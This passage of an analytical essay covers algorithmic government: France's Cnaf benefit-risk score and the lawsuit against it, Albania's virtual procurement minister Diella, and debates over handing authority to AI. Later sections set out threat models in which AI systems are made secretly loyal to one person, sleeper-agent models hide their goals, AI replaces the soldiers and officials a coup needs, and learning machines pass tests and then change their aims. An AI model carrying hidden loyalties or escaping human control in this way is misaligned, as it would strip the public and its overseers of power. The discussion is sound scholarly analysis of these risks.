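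These ideas can be tested against a system used by the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), which runs France's network of offices that pay family, housing and income-support benefits. Cnaf's software gives claimants a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that their files contain errors. Files with high scores go to investigators, who can ask for documents, consult bank records and visit the claimant's home. Staff then decide whether the claimant owes money.

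La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the code of versions of Cnaf's scoring model used before 2018 and published it in 2023. In those versions, low income, unemployment, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending a large share of income on rent, and working while receiving a disability benefit raised the score. Cnaf has changed the model since those versions.

A score can be accurate and still concentrate checks on the poor. People whose income changes every month have more to declare and more chances to make a mistake. In an invented example, an office has 10,000 claimants and can carry out 500 checks. Serious errors appear in 4 per cent of files from the 2,000 poorer households (80 files) and in 1.5 per cent of files from the other 8,000 (120 files).

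| | Random selection | Selection of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer households checked | 100 | 500 |
| Other households checked | 400 | 0 |
| Errors found, on average | 10 | 20 |
| Poorer households checked without an error | 96 | 480 |

The case for using a score is that targeting finds twice as many errors with the same number of checks. But it raises a poorer household's chance of being checked from one in twenty to one in four and cuts everyone else's to zero, although most of the errors are among the households that are no longer checked. The example also shows that Rouvroy and Berns overstate their point about false alarms, since an office that can make only 500 checks has good reason to care how many find nothing.

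Fifteen organisations challenged the scoring system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) lists among the applicants an association that helps young people access their rights. According to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement published by a French lawyers' union, the 25 organisations want the court to ban the algorithm because of the discrimination and the extent of the surveillance.

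Their strongest evidence about who is selected comes from Cnaf itself. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that Cnaf recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. A brief from La Quadrature du Net (2026) adds that the study covers both the 2018 model and its January 2026 replacement. If so, the problem is not confined to the old model. However, this is the claimants' account of the study, and an unequal effect is not automatically illegal. Under indirect discrimination law, an agency may be able to justify such an effect by showing that its method is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

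Cnaf defends its approach by pointing to its ethics committee, which includes claimants' associations and outside experts, and its charter on algorithms and AI. In April 2026 it called the new model "more transparent" and reported that its offices had carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected €508.8 million of fraud, up from €449.2 million the year before. These totals don't measure how much the score contributed to detecting fraud or whether it chose people fairly.

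A working group of Cnaf's own ethics committee was less confident than the agency. In November 2025 it noted that targeting models carried a high risk of litigation in Europe. It said the Council of Europe had urged governments since 2017 to abandon them, which meant choosing people at random or at least justifying any targeting very rigorously. The group thought a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, and regarded staff's freedom to depart from the software as the central question.

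Cnaf published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, it was still defending the secrecy of that code in court. The group then asked for the 2018 model, which was in use when the dispute began, and had received no answer by the time it filed its observations in February. The Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsman, had also made a submission. The court had told the claimants that written arguments would close at the end of January. In a joint statement published by the trade union Solidaires (2026), the claimants said they expected a public hearing in the spring. They want the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union so that a ruling would apply across the EU.

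In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net announced a separate lawsuit against agreements that let police and social agencies exchange information. It objects to benefit checks that begin with a police request, so the danger in this case comes from one official asking another for help and does not depend on a score.

The Cnaf score fits the first two stages of Rouvroy and Berns's theory well. The agency combines data that claimants supplied for other reasons, and it acts on a profile that they could not see. But the score started from a hypothesis, because officials decided in advance what the software should look for. The last stage is closer to Dubarle, because the agency acts on claimants directly rather than by subtly changing their surroundings. An investigator asks for documents, and the agency can stop payments that the household needs to live on. The State's control of the money gives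 it the power that Dubarle's ruin-or-cooperation dilemma requires.

The case is also evidence against part of Rouvroy's 2016 essay. She argues that a person's many profiles refer only to that person, outside any collective context, whereas older categories such as ethnic ones could at least lead to collective action. In France, benefit claimants' groups, unions and rights organisations recognised a common grievance and went to court together. They could do this only after outsiders had obtained the code. Rouvroy is therefore right that hidden profiles make it hard to organise, but wrong if she means that they prevent it.

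### Pencolé's objection

The philosopher Marc-Antoine Pencolé thinks that the phrase "governing machine" has become an obstacle. His study appeared in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs*, the issue co-edited by Berns, Dilhac and colleagues (2023). He places Dubarle's article in the French "quarrel over machinism" of the 1930s to 1950s, when writers such as Henri Bergson and Georges Bernanos asked whether technology was killing the human spirit. Both those who feared machines and those who welcomed them tended to treat "the human" and "technology" as separate things with opposed natures. Pencolé argues that anyone who starts from that opposition has largely decided the answer in advance and can only discuss how much humans should concede to technology.

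He prefers the approach of Simone Weil and the sociologist Georges Friedmann, who studied factory work. They held that tools had always shaped people's bodies and minds, so there was no purely human sphere to defend. The trouble in the factories was that workers could not shape the machines and procedures that shaped them. Applied to government, the practical test is whether the people subject to a system can understand, contest and change it.

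Cnaf partly passes Pencolé's test. It has claimants' associations on its ethics committee and has published its current code. But it did so after more than a year of litigation, and advisers have no power to change the model. Because human investigators carry out the checks, the test identifies this weakness much more precisely than a complaint that a machine has replaced human judgement.

Pencolé's objection applies well to Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose introduction ends with a call to refuse "the man-machine in the machine-world", but it is less fair to Dubarle. Dubarle's two conditions for stability, an unaware population or a deferential one, both concern relations between people, and they closely resemble the one-sidedness that Pencolé wants critics to look for.

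Pencolé misses this partly because of how he quotes the article. He presents the "prodigious political Leviathan" as the "only possible condition" of the masses' statistical happiness, but in Dubarle's sentence that condition is deliberate injustice, conscious of itself. Leaving out the injustice turns a warning about how some people would treat others into one about an enormous machine. Pencolé also passes over the two conditions for stability. Dubarle's long comparison between computers and the nervous system supports Pencolé's reading better, as does the closing image of a hell for lucid souls, which does sound like the quarrel over machinism.

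Pencolé pairs the article with one from 1966 by John W. Macy, an American official who praised the use of computers in federal administration. Americans were already alarmed about their privacy because of a proposal to merge the records of the census, the tax authorities, social security and other agencies, and Macy's article alarmed them more. One critic, the lawyer Arthur Miller, warned of a computer that would collect information endlessly and be unable to forget it. Kalfon's worries in 1980 are much closer to this American debate about files than to Dubarle's concern with prediction, even though Kalfon used the French phrase.

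Pencolé thinks both articles probably had modest historical influence. The French record supports this for Dubarle. Béguin's editorial in *Esprit* and Wiener's long quotation show that some people read him closely, but Kalfon does not name him, Tiqqun took one sentence from him, and Rouvroy and Berns built their theory without him. Even Wunenburger's *Le prince et l'automate* (2025), a French essay on whether cybernetic management is making rulers obsolete, never mentions him. Dubarle did, however, ask whether the forecasts would still hold once people reacted to them, a question that most of these later critics neglect.

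## Present-day AI: government decisions, concentrated power and loss of control

The systems in the French debate score people or sort their files. Current AI models can also write software, draft documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The argument about machines in government has therefore widened to include three claims that are easy to confuse: that governments will hand too many decisions to AI, that a small group will use AI to dominate everyone else, and that humanity will lose control of AI altogether.

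### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant that he said would fight corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. But in a 2026 speech, published on the Media and Information Agency's government page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that work on the new electronic procurement system was only about to start. Diella will keep a virtual file on every company, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. It will also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The government says that humans will still make the decisions.

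Officials will therefore be able to overrule Diella, but the value of that power depends on when they use it. Suppose a ministry wants 50 ambulances and the specification requires the supplier to have a repair centre in every district. If only one company meets that condition, officials choosing among the bids will have only one to consider. Whoever controls the specification largely decides who wins the tender, and Diella is meant to supervise that stage too.

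Reports conflict on the starting date. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, but Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports her saying that its use begins "within the autumn". Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

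The agency that created Diella is under investigation over alleged tender rigging and cooperation with a criminal group, according to the investigative network OCCRP, as reported in 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation does not establish guilt or show that Diella has favoured any bidder. But it does show why a minister that cannot take bribes is a weak safeguard if the people who build and maintain it can be bribed.

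Rama argues in defence that procurement has already improved. Direct negotiation without a public notice accounted for 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 and 2.4 per cent last year. Those gains came before the new system, so we can't use them to judge whether Diella works.

Diella has little in common with the machine that Dubarle imagined, since it checks companies' papers and does not forecast how a population will behave. But the promise is similar, because Rama's system is supposed to make up for the dishonesty of officials, much as Dubarle's machine might make up for the inadequacy of politicians.

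### The dispute over handing over decisions

Albania's government insists that people will continue to make decisions. In November 2026, leaders of the AI industry argued publicly about whether people should keep making decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view among employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person.

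They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI becomes demonstrably better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, more people will die if humans refuse to hand over control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that where lives and safety are at stake, people will want to "turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

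Critics think this gradually leads to the loss of self-government. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios, which had published Mills's report, of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios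 stood by the report. Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably those Mills had quoted.

The comparison with cars is reasonable for medicine and accident prevention but much weaker for government. Everyone agrees on what a crash is and can count crashes, but people disagree about what a good budget is, and no safety record could settle how much a country should spend on pensions or schools.

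Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many decisions involve both. Scoring the bids for 50 ambulances is a task with a clear end, but it also helps decide how public money is spent. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. The essay adds that the distribution could derive from human values, but a system that allocates a society's income is still governing it.

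Dubarle makes the same shift in his article, from a machine that forecasts markets to one that covers every political decision. One of his two conditions for stability was a population with enough good will to leave matters to a few privileged leaders. A handover to AI would be quite different from that arrangement if voters had approved it and could reverse it. If they could not reverse it, it would differ only in having a machine as the privileged leader.

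### AI in place of a ruler's helpers

Even dictators need soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, so a ruler can fall if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) and consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. If such systems did the work of those soldiers, civil servants and workers, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power without their cooperation.

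The systems might be openly loyal to one person, like a robot army that puts the president's orders above the law. The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its research AIs to build it into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until armies and ministries were using systems that served someone else. Or a few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and have millions of copies work out how to take power.

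Some of these steps have more evidence behind them than others. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, so secret loyalty is at least technically conceivable. The claim that AI could staff an army or a civil service is a forecast.

Dubarle's State has to make refusal ruinous because it still wants the other players to cooperate. A manufacturer it threatens with bankruptcy keeps some bargaining power as long as the plan requires a factory and someone to run it. In the scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, the ruler does not need that person. Chile's striking lorry owners could force a compromise in October 1972 because the country could not move its food and fuel without them, but a government with its own self-driving lorries would not face such a strike.

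Wiener's fear that a "block of human beings" would use governing machines to control everyone else is closer to the concern of Davidson and colleagues. He put it more bluntly in the first edition of his book, in 1950, warning of a "threatening new Fascism dependent on the *machine à gouverner*", as quoted by the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). But Wiener was thinking of machines that help a group control people, while Davidson and colleagues mainly worry about machines that let the group do without them.

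Pinker himself thinks such warnings overstate the influence of technology. He argues that freedom of thought varies with norms and institutions and hardly at all with technology. Governments burned heretics when people still wrote with quills, while modern democracies could have put a camera in every bar but have not, because their citizens would not accept it. This is good evidence against assuming that each new device brings tyranny closer. However, it all comes from a period in which rulers needed people to enforce their orders, and Davidson and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

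*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, more fairly, that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues can explain why they would fail after a ruler has deployed loyal machines. They have more difficulty explaining why generals, courts and rival companies would all allow that deployment, although they note that military competition could rush the machines into service.

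According to the report's announcement, coups deserve attention even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI. One reader objected that, in that case, a coup might be good, because it could end the race between developers that makes an AI takeover likely.

Invented figures make the disagreement clearer. Suppose an AI takeover has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would destroy the whole value of the future, while a coup would destroy a tenth of it. If 10 percentage points of coup risk are added and displace the other outcomes in proportion, they replace 3 points of AI takeover and 7 points of ordinary politics. The coups add 1 point to the expected loss and the avoided takeovers remove 3, so the expected loss falls by 2 points and the world is better off.

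A commenter in the same discussion denies that the displacement would be proportional. Such a coup succeeds only if the AI systems hand power to the person who ordered it, and systems that obedient would probably not have taken over anyway. If all 10 points replace outcomes in which ordinary politics would have continued, the coups add 1 point of loss and prevent no AI takeovers. The commenter seems right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size. The figure of one tenth is also doubtful, since according to the announcement, one person's rule over the world might be worse than an AI takeover.

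*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions whether rulers could rely on the machines. It argues that AI agents have no feelings to appeal to and no fear of prison, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, and that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. But human guards also betray rulers, and a machine without ambition might be safer if its makers could be sure what it would do. If they could not, a would-be dictator would have the same problem controlling the AI as everyone else.

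### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power gradually, without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced this idea in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment", and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how they contrasted it with a sudden loss of control.

Companies have always needed workers, and states have needed citizens who work and pay taxes. Cultures have also had to keep people productive, since groups whose beliefs ruined their members did not last. These needs have given ordinary people influence. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge falls behind its competitors, and a state loses much of its reason to look after its citizens. Politicians still pass the laws, but AI advises them on which to pass, drafts the text and interprets it afterwards. Each loss of influence makes the next harder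 to resist, because people without economic influence have less say in politics.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seek power, and every step may look sensible to the people who take it. The more familiar fear is that an AI with aims of its own will deceive its makers and then seize control.

A critic replies in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the argument does not support its conclusion. People may stop earning wages, but they will still own the capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People will also remain the main buyers of culture, so they can keep rewarding culture that is good for them. Above all, the critic cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI told them the truth, since they would learn of the danger in time and be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic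 guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what people intended. The critic adds that handing decisions to AI that shares people's aims might even be better, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

The reply is convincing about the elite, but by the critic's own account only a small fraction of people would own the capital that matters, so most people could lose their influence even if humanity as a whole did not. The critic accepts this and regards it as a new way for power to become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Both sides also assume that AI will keep improving until it can replace nearly all human work.

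The five questions from the first section separate the three claims.

| | Diella, as planned | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Officials, with AI support at every stage | One leader or a small group | People in name, AI more and more in practice |
| What does the system know about people? | Companies' entries in public registers | Whatever helps to find and defeat opponents | What it learns by doing most of the work |
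| How does it obtain compliance? | Companies want the state's contracts | Loyal machines defeat or replace those who refuse | People have little left to bargain with |
| What keeps its predictions stable? | Fixed rules, until bidders learn to exploit them | Secrecy at first, then force | People's dependence on the system |
| Does it have aims of its own? | No | No, if it stays loyal | Not necessarily, though slightly wrong aims would make things worse |

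### Wiener's learning machines

Dubarle does not discuss a machine with aims of its own. The closest he comes is the sort of madness that a faulty program can cause, but that is only a malfunction, which a person with access to the switch can correct.

A passage that Wiener wrote a few pages after his answer to Dubarle is the closer precursor of present worries. He uses old stories to distinguish two kinds of decision-making machine. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's tale, which gives a father exactly the money he wished for, but as compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that can learn is like the genie in the bottle, and will "in no way be obliged" to make the decisions people would have made or would accept.

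He explains how this could happen in his earlier pages on chess. A designer can build the rules of chess into a learning machine as fixed constraints or as preferences that the machine can alter. If the rules are only preferences, the machine may turn "without notice" into one that does something else entirely. It has no fault to repair, and its owner may not realise for some time that it has stopped playing chess.

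Wiener extended the warning to armies, corporations and government offices that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". He says these are machines too, and just as dangerous to anyone who asks them the wrong question. His argument is close to the idea of gradual disempowerment, which also concerns what institutions do when nobody in them is responsible for the result.

His reassurance that the governing machine was too crude to take control has held up less well. It rested on the weakness of the machines of his day, which, he wrote, saves us "so far". According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026 and that it speeds up work on the next model. Such systems are not too crude to pursue a goal through a long and complicated task.

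A system can be very good at reaching the goals that people give it and still have no wish to rule them. As Pinker says, being smart is not the same as wanting something. He also argued in 2019 that AI could handle only problems that need no step-by-step or abstract reasoning, but that part of his case has aged as badly as Wiener's. He thinks it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge without testing it. But people competing to build such an AI may cut the tests short, and a machine whose preferences shift as it learns can pass a test and then change.

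The introduction printed above Pinker's essay quotes Wiener's remark that the danger comes not from the machine but from "what man makes of it", and presents it as a tribute to the power of ideas over technology. The remark comes from Wiener's discussion of Dubarle, and in the same sentence Wiener says he is underlining a warning by the novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined machines conquering mankind by using people as their organs. It is much less reassuring in that context. Pinker also credits the phrase *machine à gouverner* to Wiener, so at least some of Dubarle's influence on the argument about AI has come under Wiener's name.

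### Whether better prediction would help

If the machines are no longer crude, they might also be able to handle the instability that Dubarle thought would make their forecasts fail. Computer scientists study this problem as "performative prediction", a term that Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

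Perdomo and colleagues studied a system that repeatedly makes predictions, collects data on how people respond and retrains on that data. They proved that, under certain conditions on how the system measures its errors, the predictions settle if people's behaviour shifts little enough when the predictions change. If behaviour shifts too much, the predictions may never settle. The two invented markets in the first section illustrate both outcomes. The theorem does not guarantee that the system settles on the most accurate prediction it could have made, let alone one that is good for people.

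More capable AI would help a planner estimate how people react and allow for it in advance. It would still need honest data and lasting patterns of reaction, and a powerful state may destroy both. In a 2025 conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem". People who live under repression behave strategically, so their data contain less information for training AI, and more repression makes the data worse. A 2026 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment describes the same effect in censorship. Citizens keep quiet or invent new puns and euphemisms, so the censor's software gets fewer examples of what it is supposed to catch.

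A better algorithm does not solve this, because the missing information was never in the data. Citizens may also have their own AI. If every buyer in the invented market had an assistant that read the government's forecast and adjusted their order within seconds, reactions would probably be faster and stronger, and the forecasts harder to stabilise.

A state can also make its forecasts come true by controlling the outcome. If a government predicts that the manufacturer who refuses to follow the plan will go bankrupt, and then cuts off the firm's credit, it will be right however little it understands about the firm. Its record of prediction would improve as its power grew, and anyone who judged the machine by its accuracy would conclude that it should be given more power.
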